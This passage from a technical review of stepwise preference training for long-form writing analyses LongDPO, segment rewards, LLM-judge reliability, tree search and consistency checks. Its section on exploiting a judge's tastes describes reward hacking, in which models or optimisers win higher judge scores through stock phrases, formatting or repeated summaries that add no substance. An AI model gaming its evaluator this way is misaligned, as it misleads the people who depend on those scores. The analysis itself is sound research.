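Judging each step separately avoids applying one verdict to every part of a report, but developers then have to decide where each step ends and what the judge should look for in an unfinished text.

### Blocks, sections, stages and sentences

In LongDPO, Ping and colleagues divide texts by length, into steps of up to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The first step of the bus report would contain the summary and the sections on the present fleet and vehicles, and the second would contain those on charging, costs and air quality. This method needs no outline and works for any kind of text. But a step can end in the middle of an argument, and one score for three parts is still imprecise. Under the earlier illustration's assumptions, a verdict on three parts matches the verdict on any one of them about 70% of the time.

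Xu and colleagues divide texts by topic. They call their steps paragraphs, but these average about 1,480 tokens and each has its own title in an outline, so they are really sections of a report. The judge receives the request, the outline and the earlier sections along with the new one, so it can check whether the new section covers its topic and follows from what precedes it. Because the earlier sections used in training come from reference reports, the model gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes.

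In *SuperWriter* (2025), the steps are the stages of planning, drafting and revising. A judge that reads only the plan can notice that the bus report has no part on charging before the model writes any prose. At the revision stage, it can compare the text before and after to see whether the model fixed the faults. *R2-Write* (2026) also trains models to reflect and revise as they write, and adding process rewards improved its results further. However, stages differ greatly in size, and if the draft is a complete report, a single verdict on it is as coarse as outcome supervision.

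Research on factual accuracy uses much smaller units. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B, and a specialised model marked each sentence as correct or incorrect. They paired the answer with the highest share of correct sentences with the one with the lowest. They then applied DPO, but excluded from the loss any incorrect sentences in the chosen answer and any correct sentences in the rejected one. On 177 test questions, the share of correct sentences was 49.2% before training, 68.4% after ordinary DPO and 77.5% after DPO with these exclusions. The model that had marked the training data also scored these test answers. On FactScore, a separate measure on which all the models scored much lower, the exclusions raised the share of correct facts from 23.4% to 25.6%.

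The two answers diverge from the start, so they are not stepwise preference pairs. *FactAlign* (2024) comes closer by treating each sentence as a continuation of the prompt and all earlier sentences. It labels a sentence as chosen if a large enough share of its individual claims is correct. It trains the model with a variant of KTO, a method related to DPO that needs no pairs because it learns from single texts marked good or bad.

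A sentence is short enough for a judge to check against a source, and judging each sentence separately shows which ones contain errors. But a true sentence may still be irrelevant to the report, repeat an earlier point or fail to support the conclusion.

### How many segments

Xu and colleagues tested different step sizes by training Qwen3-8B on reports divided into different numbers of segments. They scored the results on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions that call for long reports. The segment lengths below are estimates based on their reports' average length of about 6,400 tokens.

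| Segments | Approximate tokens per segment | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,200 | 34.26 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 35.64 |
| 6 | 1,070 | 36.95 |
| 8 | 800 | 33.20 |
| 10 | 640 | 33.58 |

The best score, 36.95, is higher than 35.61, the main result Xu and colleagues give for the same model. That main result is almost identical to the score for four segments, which makes sense because their training reports have three to six sections, averaging just over four.

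The same model scored 33.42 when it learned from one verdict per document. Segment feedback was therefore clearly better with four or six segments, but no better with eight and hardly better with ten. The scores in the table differ by up to 3.75 points, which is more than the main result's 2.19-point gain over document feedback, so a poorly chosen number of segments can cancel the whole benefit.

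Xu and colleagues suggest that large segments make feedback too sparse and that very small ones damage the document's coherence. This is plausible, but the test does not isolate the effect of feedback. Their models write one segment at a time, each under its own title, so changing the number of segments also changes how the report is organised. Xu and colleagues also give only one score for each setting, with no estimate of how much it would vary if they repeated the training. Six segments may be best for reports of this size but not for a novel or a manual. LongDPO's 2,048-token blocks would correspond to about three segments on this scale.

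### Instructions for the judge

LongDPO's judge is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which rates each block on seven principles:

- factual accuracy
- usefulness for the user's purpose
- safety
- correct format and logical consistency
- varied and comprehensive information with little repetition
- a good reading experience
- insight

For each principle, the judge spreads a total weight of 1 over the marks from 1 to 5. If it puts 0.7 on a mark of 4 and 0.3 on a mark of 3, the rating is 3.7. The block's score is the average of the seven ratings. Fractional ratings are useful because a judge limited to whole marks will often give two candidates the same mark.

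The simple average lets style compensate for errors. Suppose one version of a block contains an invented battery price and gets 2 for accuracy and 4 for everything else. Another is accurate but a little dull, and gets 3 for reading experience, 3 for insight and 4 for everything else. Both average 3.71. Ping and colleagues limit this problem with a separate check that compares each block with facts recorded from earlier blocks, but a new false claim can pass if it contradicts none of those facts.

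The judge is also told to ignore the user's length requirements. A 1,500-word block cannot satisfy a request for 4,000 words, so a judge that enforced the request would mark down most blocks for being too short. If training on these scores brings the finished texts closer to the requested length, the effect must therefore be indirect.

The other instructions suit partial texts less well. The top mark is for a response that fully addresses every aspect of the request. To earn it, the opening block of the bus report would have to cover charging, costs and risks as well as the present fleet. A judge that applied this definition literally would favour blocks that rush through the whole subject.

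Xu and colleagues use Gemini-2.5-Flash to score each section from 0 to 5 on adherence, coherence and relevance, then average the three scores. Adherence is whether the section keeps to its title, coherence is whether it is logical and follows from the text before it, and relevance is whether it answers the user's request. A judge can assess all three without seeing later sections. But none of them measures factual accuracy, so a section on costs with an invented battery price could get full marks.

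For the document-level comparison, Xu and colleagues wrote a different prompt, which instructs the judge to give a single score based on usability, relevance and fluency. Their two main conditions therefore differ in both the judging criteria and the amount of text judged.

Criteria can also vary with the request. In *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes 15 to 20 criteria for each writing task and merges them into five to eight. Each requirement should be covered exactly once, so that none goes unrewarded or gets too much weight through duplication. Zhao and colleagues judge only finished texts, on the grounds that organisation, support and consistency depend on relations across the whole text. Their 4-billion-parameter model improved from 0.681 to 0.863 on WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 writing tasks. Whole-text feedback can therefore accompany large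 gains when the criteria are detailed, but part of the improvement may have come from other features of the method, since the model also read the criteria before writing and first learned from texts by a 32-billion-parameter model.

### A good passage and a good whole

A judge of an unfinished text can be asked whether the latest passage is good, or whether it will lead to a good whole. Reinforcement learning has a name for the quantity that answers the latter question. The value of an unfinished text is the expected score of the finished one:

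$$V_\pi(x, s_1, \dots, s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(y) \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t\big]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $s_1, \dots, s_t$ are the steps so far, $R(y)$ is the score of the complete text $y$, and the average is over all the ways the model $\pi$ might continue. The judges used by Ping and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues rate the quality of the passage instead of its value. The table of 60 buses in part two had lower quality but higher value than the lively account of the depot. Value also depends on which model continues the text, since the table has little value if the model never refers back to it.

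Quality and value can also differ when a passage is good but in the wrong place. Suppose part three, on vehicles, explains at length how diesel exhaust damages health. The explanation is clear and relevant to the council's request, so the judge gives it a high score. When the model reaches part six, on air quality, it has to repeat the explanation or leave it out. As with the mistaken bus count, a judge that notices the problem takes points off part six, even though part three caused it. Sentence-level fact-checking doesn't catch the problem, since every sentence is true.

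Omissions are harder still to assign to a step. A section on costs may contain only correct figures and still mislead the council by leaving out the price of replacing batteries. A judge that reads the section right after it is written cannot determine whether a later section on risks will mention battery replacement. Once the report is finished, a judge can confirm the omission, but no single step is clearly responsible for it.

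Training on sentences can encourage omissions, because a fact that the model leaves out has no sentence for the judge to mark. When Gu and colleagues tested their model on biographies, it had become more reliable partly by writing less. The share of correct facts rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the average number of correct facts fell from 16.8 to 12.2, while the number of incorrect facts fell faster, from 31.6 to 15.2. On questions like those in its training data, the number of correct sentences rose, so the loss of content is not inevitable.

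One way to estimate a candidate's value is to finish the text from it several times and average the final scores. This requires generating much more text. Four versions of part two of the bus report total 2,000 words, and finishing each version four times adds another 48,000, since six parts remain. The scores are also only as reliable as the judge is on long texts, because it has to read the whole report.

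### How reliable judges are on long texts

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 judges and reward models on responses averaging about 3,000 tokens. In most tasks, the judge had to pick the best of four responses. A 3-billion-parameter classifier that outputs only a score had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.9%, and GPT-4.1 reached 74.6%.

Language models did much worse when they scored each response separately. Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 73.6% to 40.8% overall, and from 72.2% to 36.9% on writing. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to ties, which they counted as errors. This matters because Xu and colleagues also use Gemini-2.5-Flash as their judge, and their method, like that of Ping and colleagues, scores candidates one at a time. Decimal and weighted scores should produce fewer ties, but they cannot make a judge better at telling similar passages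 apart.

Huang and colleagues took their correct answers from GPT-4o's scores, which Gemini-2.5-Pro checked, except in mathematics. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with other language models more than agreement with people. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used expert judgements and longer texts, averaging 9,250 tokens. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini averaged 39% accuracy across its tasks and GLM-5.1 averaged 61%. On pairs of creative texts, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-5.2 was right 53% of the time and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on was right 64%.

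Detailed criteria raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on one set of research reports from 47% to 71%, but lowered its accuracy on the content of scientific surveys from 33% to 20%.

Errors like these weaken whole-text feedback more than step feedback. Suppose a judge is right with probability $p$, whichever parts of a text happen to be better, and a correct whole-text verdict agrees with a given part with probability $a$. The judge's actual verdict then agrees with that part with probability

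$$pa + (1-p)(1-a)$$

For eight independent parts, $a$ is about 0.615. If the judge's accuracy $p$ is 0.65, the whole-text verdict is right about a given part only 53% of the time, whereas an equally accurate verdict on that part alone is right 65% of the time. A step judge could therefore be much less accurate than a whole-text judge and still give better information about local quality. It may well be less accurate if the alternatives for a step are very similar.

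A judge that evaluates each step must also read the text before it, which gets longer with every step. Huang and colleagues inserted a factual error or a harmful phrase into texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and a harmless passage at the same place in a second copy. GPT-4o was less likely to prefer the copy with the harmless passage when the text was longer or the error was near the middle. A trained classifier was less sensitive to length, but detected errors best near the end.

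In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied judges that compare two answers to a question about a long document. Four judges, two of them with 70 billion parameters, mostly did well on documents under 1,000 tokens, but all four fell below 50% accuracy at about 4,000. Some failures came from not following the required answer format, and the correct answers came from automatic measures such as word overlap. Still, the result is worrying for LongDPO, whose 70-billion-parameter judge may have to read three earlier blocks, or 6,144 tokens, before it reaches the fourth.

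Stronger judges have since done better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 stayed about 81% accurate on the same benchmark as the length increased from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Kev-4B, a small model built to make decisions, scored 78% at 4,000 tokens but about 20 points lower at 8,000.

Even a strong judge cannot detect a contradiction with a document it has not seen. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three judges to find claims that their source did not support. Their balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5, was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. If the council supplied its fleet records with the request, a judge would need them to check part two, but not all of them at once. Given only the most relevant 11% of a source, judges still found 98% of the errors they had found with the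 full source.

Feedback from a judge that lacks the necessary material can make answers worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers after feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of instructions that the answers satisfied fell from 84% to 70%, but rose from 84% to 87% when they told the model to revise without feedback. The experiment involved no training, but training on such a judge's preferences could teach a model the same bad changes permanently.

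### Exploiting a judge's tastes

A judge's random errors partly cancel out over many preference pairs, but its consistent biases do not. If it slightly favours a certain style, training keeps pushing the model towards that style, whether or not the text improves. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser raised its scores by wrapping every explanation in standard phrases that used the judge's preferred vocabulary but added no meaning.

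The examples Xu and colleagues give of better writing show how hard it can be to separate style from substance. In a report on financial risk, the model trained on segment rewards uses bold labels to divide the ways risk spreads into direct and indirect, and lists three methods of measuring risk as bullet points. The model trained on document rewards covers similar material in ordinary paragraphs. Xu and colleagues interpret the labels and lists as signs of deeper understanding. The division into direct and indirect risk may be clearer, but a model could also learn to use bold type and bullet points because this judge scores them higher.

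Step feedback can multiply such habits. Suppose a judge gives a slightly higher score to any part of the bus report that ends with a short summary, because the summary makes it feel complete. The model then learns to end all eight parts this way. The report becomes repetitive, even though each summary looks reasonable on its own. The judge can notice the pattern only if it reads the earlier parts closely and its criteria penalise repetition. LongDPO's principles include repetition, but the three criteria of Xu and colleagues do not.

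One safeguard is to evaluate the trained model with a judge that wasn't used in training. Xu and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash for both training and their main evaluation, then repeated part of the evaluation with a Qwen model. Segment feedback still scored higher than document feedback for Qwen3-8B, but its lead shrank from 2.19 points to 1.19. Some of the original gain may have come from the model learning what Gemini scores highly, although the lead could also have shrunk because different judges use their scales differently.

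A second judge is only a partial check, because judges share many errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge made on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical answers. Three other language models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, against a baseline of 27.5%. When two judges agree that a trained model writes better, they may share a bias toward its style, so human readers are needed to rule this out.

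## Finding preference pairs with a judge at every step of a tree search

A stepwise preference pair needs two continuations of the same prefix. Complete texts generated separately seldom share a prefix beyond the request, so LongDPO builds a tree. The root is the request, each node below it is a step of up to 2,048 tokens, and the path from the root to a node is an unfinished text. Sibling nodes, which have the same parent, continue the same prefix, so they can form a pair.

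Ping and colleagues randomly sampled 2,500 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and built a tree for each. The two LongWriter models they were training wrote the steps, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged them.

### How the tree grows

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) became popular in 2006 through programs that play Go. A standard search repeats four operations. In selection, the program starts from the current position and follows promising moves down the tree. In expansion, it adds a new move to the tree. In simulation, it plays the game to the end, often with random moves. In back-propagation, it adds the result to the record of every position on the path. After thousands of simulated games, moves that tend to lead to wins have high average results.

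LongDPO keeps selection, expansion and back-propagation, but replaces simulation with a rating from the judge. To expand a node, the model samples four candidates for the next step at a temperature of 0.7. The candidates still differ, but less than at a temperature of 1, because the lower temperature makes likely tokens likelier. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1 would have 64% and 36% at 0.7. The judge then rates each candidate on the seven principles, given the earlier steps, and the average rating becomes the candidate's value. When a path reaches a leaf, back-propagation uses the leaf's value to update the nodes above it and raises their visit counts.

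The tree has at most four layers, so no text in it exceeds 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words. The 4,000-word bus report fits into three layers. A request for 10,000 words would produce pairs only for the first 6,000, and the model would get no step-level training in ending such a text.

### The selection formula

To decide which node to expand, LongDPO computes an upper confidence bound (UCB) for each candidate $i$:

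$$\mathrm{UCB}_i = v_i + \alpha\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{N_i}{1+n_i}\right)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the candidate's value, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has visited it, $N_i$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of exploration. The first term favours candidates with good ratings, and the second favours candidates that the search has rarely visited.

The usual formula is called UCT, for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *FastMCTS*, use it to search for solutions to mathematics problems:

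$$\mathrm{UCT}_i = \frac{w_i}{n_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_i}{n_i}}$$

where $w_i$ is the total value of the results found below node $i$ and $c$ plays the part of $\alpha$. The exploration bonus in UCT shrinks as a node collects visits, because its average becomes more reliable. In LongDPO's formula the division is inside the logarithm, so the bonus depends almost entirely on the node's share of its parent's visits. The following table gives the bonus for a node that receives a quarter of those visits, with $\alpha = 1$ and $c = \sqrt{2}$.

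| Visits to the parent | Visits to the node | UCT bonus | LongDPO bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.61 | 1.64 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.09 | 1.66 |

After 10,000 visits, a UCT search would choose among candidates almost entirely by their averages, while LongDPO's formula would keep spreading visits among them no matter how much evidence had accumulated.

The LongDPO formula is also undefined in some cases. If a parent has been visited once and that visit went to the node in question, the ratio is 1/2, so its logarithm is negative and has no real square root. Counting the parent's own expansion as an extra visit would avoid this. A misplaced bracket may explain both problems, since $\sqrt{2\ln N_i/(1+n_i)}$ would behave much like the standard bonus.

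The added 1 in the denominator keeps the bonus for an unvisited node finite, so the search can ignore a bad candidate. This is reasonable because LongDPO's judge has already rated all four candidates. In UCT, the bonus for an unvisited node is infinite, which forces the search to try every child once before it returns to any of them. A Go program needs this because it has no estimate of a move's value until it has played the move out.

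### One layer with four candidates

Suppose the model has written the first block of the bus report, which contains the summary and the sections on the current fleet and vehicles. It then samples four versions of the second block, on charging, costs and air quality. The ratings in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Judge's rating | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | Clear and detailed, but the budget covers 80 buses |
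| B | 3.6 | Good on costs, thin on air quality |
| C | 3.3 | Accurate but repetitive |
| D | 2.8 | Vague about charging |

The search has not visited any of the four, and they have the same parent, so they all get the same exploration bonus. It is 0 if the parent's count is 1 and $1.79\alpha$ if the count is 5. Either way, the order is A, B, C, D, the same as in the judge's ratings.

LongDPO then goes down this list and checks each candidate for contradictions with earlier steps. Candidate A fails because the first block gave the fleet size as 60 buses. Candidate B passes, and the model continues from it to write the third block.

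The exploration bonus can change the order only if the search returns to the same point. Suppose it has been through B once, so that B has one visit and its parent has two, and B's value is still 3.6. The bonus is now 0 for B and $1.18\alpha$ for C. If $\alpha$ is above about 0.25, C overtakes B and the search continues the report from C. Ping and colleagues don't report $\alpha$ or how many times the search goes down the tree, so it is unclear whether exploration ever affected their data.

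### How much of this is Monte Carlo search

Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by averaging random samples. In *FastMCTS*, the score of a step is the share of sampled continuations from that step that reach the right answer. LongDPO also samples its candidates at random, but it never finishes the text from each candidate. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero also does without simulated games, but its neural network had learned from finished games to predict the winner, while LongDPO's judge rates only the quality of the passage.

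Back-propagation could partly make up for this if the search went down the tree many times. Good third and fourth blocks would raise the value of the second block they grew from, so later descents could favour openings that lead to good continuations. But a single descent picks every block on the path before back-propagation can affect the choice, and the siblings it passes over have no continuations to compare.

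Other details of LongDPO suggest a single descent, or something close to it. The method takes one pair from each layer, but after several descents a layer would contain candidates with different parents, so the two in a pair might not share a prefix. The record of facts used in the consistency check also assumes one selected step per layer. On this reading, LongDPO is stepwise best-of-four sampling with a filter for contradictions. At each step, the model writes four candidates and continues from the best one that passes the filter.

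This simple procedure can still select much better text than choosing among finished responses. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that steps are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, and that step quality has a standard deviation of 1. The best of four candidates is on average 1.03 above the mean, so selecting four steps one at a time gains 4.1 in total. The totals of four complete texts have a standard deviation of 2, so selecting the best of them gains only 2.1. Both procedures require the model to write 16 steps. For a text of $T$ steps, stepwise selection gains $\sqrt{T}$ times as much as selecting among complete texts.

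LongDPO therefore gives the model both finer-grained feedback and better text to imitate. If the trained model improves, some of the improvement may come from the better text and would have appeared even if training had treated the examples as whole texts. The gain from selection will be smaller than $\sqrt{T}$ in practice, because the judge makes mistakes and because a step that looks best on its own may be a poor basis for the next one.

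### Choosing the pair

In each layer, LongDPO considers the candidates that pass the consistency check and uses the one with the highest average rating as the chosen step. It picks another candidate at random as the rejected step. In the example, B is the chosen step. If any of the other candidates can be picked, A, C and D each have a one-in-three chance of being the rejected step.

Pairing B with A would teach the model to prefer the version with the right number of buses, even though the judge rated it 0.3 lower. But the pair doesn't identify the number as the reason for the preference. Step-level DPO lowers the probability of all of A, including the clear and detailed passages that earned its 3.9, so the credit assignment problem still occurs within the block.

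Random rejection also produces contrasts of very different sizes. The following table again assumes normally distributed ratings and gives the average gap in standard deviations of the rating. The last column estimates how often the chosen step is really better if noise accounts for half the variance in the judge's ratings.

| Rejected step | Average gap in rating | Chosen step really better |
|---|---|---|
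| Second best | 0.73 | 68% |
| Third best | 1.33 | 80% |
| Worst | 2.06 | 89% |
| Random sibling | 1.37 | 79% |

Rejecting a random sibling gives, on average, two-thirds of the contrast of rejecting the worst candidate. About a third of the pairs set the best step against the second best, and with this much noise, roughly one in three of those pairs would have the worse step marked as preferred. Always rejecting the worst candidate would make the labels more reliable. However, the worst of four may be obviously bad, such as one that repeats a sentence until the token limit, and a model that rarely does this learns little from the comparison. With random siblings, training also covers more of the ordinary faults in the model's writing. Ping and colleagues do not compare the two rules, but they use random rejection for their whole-response baseline as well, so the choice does not favour either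 method.

The prefixes in these pairs are better than those the model will face after training. For example, the pair for the fourth block follows three blocks that were each chosen over other candidates, and the second and third also passed a check for contradictions. The model therefore gets little practice in continuing from its own mistakes, as is also the case when Xu and colleagues use reference reports as prefixes.

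A tree yields at most four pairs, so 2,500 requests yield at most 10,000. The actual number is probably much lower, because Ping and colleagues sampled the requests at random and many everyday requests need only a short answer. If the model answers within 2,048 tokens, the tree has a single layer, and its stepwise preference pair is a pair of complete responses.

### The memory pool

The check that removed candidate A uses what Ping and colleagues call a global memory pool, a list of factual statements from the steps selected so far. It works as follows:

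1. After each selection, the judge extracts factual statements from the selected step. It leaves out introductions, transitions, summaries and inferences, and replaces pronouns with names so that each statement makes sense alone.
2. The judge compares each statement with its own knowledge, and LongDPO discards those that conflict with it. The rest join the pool.
3. In the next layer, LongDPO cuts a candidate into chunks of 128 words. An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, compares every chunk with every statement in the pool.
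4. For each statement, LongDPO keeps the chunks with a similarity of at least 0.8 and asks the judge whether they contradict it.
5. If the judge finds no contradiction, LongDPO selects the candidate. Otherwise it moves on to the candidate with the next-highest UCB score.

The pool is empty at the first layer, so the first block gets no check. After that block, the pool might contain "The town operates 60 diesel buses" and "The oldest buses entered service in 2009". A full block of 1,500 words has about 12 chunks. If one of candidate A's chunks is about replacing "all 80 buses in the fleet", it will probably be similar enough to the first statement that the judge sees the two together and can easily spot the conflict. Comparing short passages avoids the difficulty judges have with errors in the middle of long texts.

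The check can miss a contradiction when the relevant words make up only a small part of a chunk. If a 128-word passage on battery prices mentions 80 buses once, its similarity to a sentence about the fleet could be below 0.8, and the judge would never see it. Contradictions that require arithmetic are even harder to catch. If the report has 60 buses at £400,000 each, they should cost £24 million in total. A later block that gives a total of £32 million implies 80 buses, but the judge would have to combine two stored statements to notice, and the check takes them one at a time.

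The check also compares a candidate only with earlier steps, so it misses contradictions within a step. Suppose the first block lists 60 buses in its part on the present fleet, but its part on vehicles says 80 will be replaced. Neither number is in the pool when the judge rates the block. Both may enter the pool afterwards, and any later block that gives the size of the fleet will then contradict one of them.

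LongDPO compares statements with the judge's knowledge to keep false ones out of the pool, but this comparison does not remove them from the chosen text. Suppose the selected block gives a battery price that the judge marks as false. The price stays out of the pool, but the block remains the chosen step, and training makes the model more likely to write it. A later block can also give a different price without failing the check, because the first price is not in the pool.

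Many of the facts that matter most to consistency are ones the judge cannot verify, such as the number of buses in one town or the name of a character's sister. The prompt lets the judge mark such statements as unsure. They should presumably stay in the pool, since they do not conflict with the judge's knowledge and the pool would be of little use without them. Fictional facts, however, can conflict with that knowledge, as in a story where the moon has two cities. If the judge applies the rule literally, the pool loses this fact, and a later chapter can mention three cities without the contradiction being detected.

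The wording of the prompts may also cause errors. The judge's comparison of a statement with its own knowledge is labelled "Validity", but "True" means that the statement contradicts that knowledge. A judge that reads the label in its ordinary sense would keep false statements and discard true ones. In the prompt for finding contradictions, the first instruction is to look for strong evidence of a conflict, but the last is to check only whether the passage supports the statement. If a passage on charging neither supports nor contradicts the statement about 60 buses, the two instructions lead to different verdicts.

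False alarms become more likely as the pool grows. If 30 statements each match some passage in a candidate and the judge wrongly reports a contradiction 2% of the time, a candidate with no contradictions still fails with probability $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. If errors were independent across candidates, all four would fail together about 4% of the time, and Ping and colleagues do not explain what the search does then. More often, a false alarm would make LongDPO reject the best candidate and choose a weaker one.

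### Rewriting weak steps

The best of four candidates can still be poor. When Ping and colleagues examined 1,000 randomly selected pairs, they found that many of the chosen steps had low ratings. Sampling more candidates would help, but long steps take a lot of compute to generate and the gains diminish. Under the normal assumption used above, the best of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for the best of four, but requires generating twice as much text. Ping and colleagues instead had the model use the judge's advice to rewrite every chosen step with an average rating of 2.5 or less, on a scale where 2 means significant problems and 3 means acceptable.

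The judge produces the advice by comparing the chosen step with its siblings on one principle at a time. Suppose the chosen version of the third block, on risks and the recommendation, averages 2.4 and gets 2 for insight. A sibling averages 2.1 but gets 3.5 for insight, because it considers what would happen if the battery supplier went bankrupt. The judge receives both versions and the principle. It explains why the sibling scores higher, may quote a relevant passage, rates its confidence from 1 to 5, and writes a suggestion of one or two sentences, such as "Name specific supply risks and explain how the council could prepare for them".

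LongDPO ranks the critiques by confidence and adds at most three of the suggestions to the model's input, after the request and the earlier steps. The model then writes the step again. By the formula for this stage, the input does not include the first draft, so the model could lose whatever was good about it. LongDPO uses the new version as the chosen step without a second rating or consistency check. The advice should usually help, but some rewritten steps may be worse than the originals or contradict earlier steps.

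The judge critiques a candidate on a principle only if a sibling scored higher on it. If all four versions of the third block ignore the risk of power cuts and score equally badly for insight, the judge writes no suggestion for insight. The prompt also presents the sibling's higher rating as deserved, so even if the difference was noise, the judge has to justify it and turn the justification into advice.

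Ping and colleagues say they did the rewriting after collecting the pairs, but their diagram's caption places it while the tree is growing. If it happens afterwards, later steps continue from the original text. The model then learns to prefer the rewritten second block, but the pair for the third block still has the weak original second block in its prefix.

Rewriting also changes the relation between the chosen step and the input on which the model trains. Let $x$ be the prefix, $z$ the suggestions and $s'$ the rewritten step. The model writes the step with the suggestions in view, but training makes it more probable without them:

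$$s' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z), \qquad \text{training raises } \pi_\theta(s' \mid x) \text{ relative to the rejected step}$$

This is deliberate, because users will not supply the judge's suggestions and the model has to learn to write as if it had received them. If the advice to discuss supply risks improves many reports, the model can learn to discuss such risks unprompted.

The mismatch also has drawbacks. Some choices in the rewritten step make sense only given the advice, and the model may have given them a low probability without it. The rewritten step could also contain a phrase that responds to the suggestions, such as "to add more concrete detail", which training would then reinforce. The model wrote the rejected step without advice, so that step has none of these traces, and the model could learn to distinguish the two steps by features unrelated to quality.

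Ratings identify the better of the model's own texts, but with rewriting the model can also learn what to write from the suggestions of a model with 70 billion parameters. Developers could use the same kind of advice to improve complete responses before whole-response DPO, so any gain LongDPO gets from rewriting is not in itself a gain from judging step by step.

### Cost per request

An alternative to the tree is to sample four complete responses, as Ping and colleagues did to build the pairs for their whole-response baseline. The following estimates assume a text that fills all four layers of the tree. They exclude the request, the judge's instructions and written answers, the consistency checks and the rewriting.

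| Method | Steps written | Tokens written | Ratings | Tokens the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four complete responses | 16 | 32,768 | 4 | 32,768 |
| One descent of the tree | 16 | 32,768 | 16 | 81,920 |
| Two descents that separate at the first layer | 28 | 57,344 | 28 | 155,648 |
| Every branch of the tree | 340 | 696,320 | 340 | 2,564,096 |

One descent of the tree generates the same number of tokens as four complete responses. Both methods train on half of those tokens, since whole-response DPO compares two texts of 8,192 tokens and step-level DPO compares four pairs of 2,048-token steps. From the same amount of generated text, the tree search produces four preference pairs instead of the one produced by whole-response sampling.

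The extra computation comes from the judge, which has to reread the earlier blocks with every candidate. The judge is also about nine times the size of the 8-billion-parameter model that writes the steps. If computation per token is proportional to model size, the judge does about 22 times as much computation as the writer in one descent, and writing and rating together take about 2.3 times as much as writing and rating four complete responses. But sibling candidates share the same prefix, so software that stores the judge's computation for the prefix can remove most of the extra.

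The number of consistency checks is harder to estimate because it depends on how many statements a text contains. Suppose each selected block contributes 20. If the first candidate passes at every layer, LongDPO compares 20 statements with the second block, 40 with the third and 60 with the fourth. That takes up to 120 further calls to the judge, or 30 if only a quarter of the statements match a passage closely enough. These calls are short, but their number grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Extracting the statements takes another call per selected block. Rewriting a weak step adds a critique for each principle on which a sibling did better, or up to seven calls if LongDPO uses one sibling per principle. It also adds up to 2,048 tokens of writing.

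A search with true simulations would take much more computation, since the model would have to finish the text from each candidate. Li and colleagues reduce this computation in mathematics by keeping every simulated solution in the tree, whereas a standard search would discard it after recording the result. On hard English-language problems, their search found an average of 5.88 correct solutions per problem using 26,200 tokens, while independent sampling found 3.46 using 27,800. The comparison somewhat overstates the tree's advantage, because solutions that share their first steps are partly copies of one another. The search also gave the model varying sets of worked examples, which Li and colleagues say helped it solve more problems.

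## Finding preference pairs by passing final scores back through a tree

In LongDPO, Ping and colleagues use a judge to rate the quality of each step as soon as the model writes it. The alternative is to estimate the step's value, the expected score of the finished text, by continuing the text to its end several times and averaging the final scores. Each continuation is called a rollout.

### Precedents in mathematics

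Rollouts suit mathematics because a program can check each final answer. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used them to label steps without human annotators. A model completes the solution several times from each step, and the label depends on how often it reaches the right answer. If three of four completions succeed, for example, the step can get a label of 0.75. The labels train a reward model, which supplies step rewards for reinforcement learning. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. When the reward model also chose among several solutions to each problem, accuracy reached 89.1% and 43.5%.

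Xie, Goyal and colleagues turned such values into preference pairs in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024). Their Monte Carlo tree search continues each solution to its end and scores it by combining the correctness of the answer with the model's confidence in its reasoning. At each depth, the sibling steps with the highest and lowest values form a pair for DPO. The updated model then builds the next set of trees. A pair counts for less if the search visited both siblings about equally often. If it visited the chosen step three times as often as the rejected one, for example, training treats the preference as 75% certain.

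Xie and colleagues also ran DPO on whole solutions with a comparable computing budget, so this is one of the fairer tests of step-level preferences. Both methods started from the same Mistral model, which scored 75.9% on GSM8K and 28.9% on MATH. Step-level pairs raised these scores to 80.7% and 32.2%, and whole-solution pairs raised them to 79.7% and 32.9%. Step-level pairs also led on four sets of science and common-sense questions, by 11.7 points on CommonsenseQA and by about 1 point on each of the other three.

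Label errors limited the gains in mathematics. When Xie and colleagues let the search use reference solutions, the accuracy of its training signals rose from 81.2% to 97.9%, and the model's scores rose to 81.8% on GSM8K and 34.7% on MATH. Essays have no reference solutions, so label errors can't be removed this way.

### SuperWriter's three stages

*SuperWriter* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to long-form writing. It uses only three steps (planning, drafting and revising), so it is practical for the model to finish the text many times from each.

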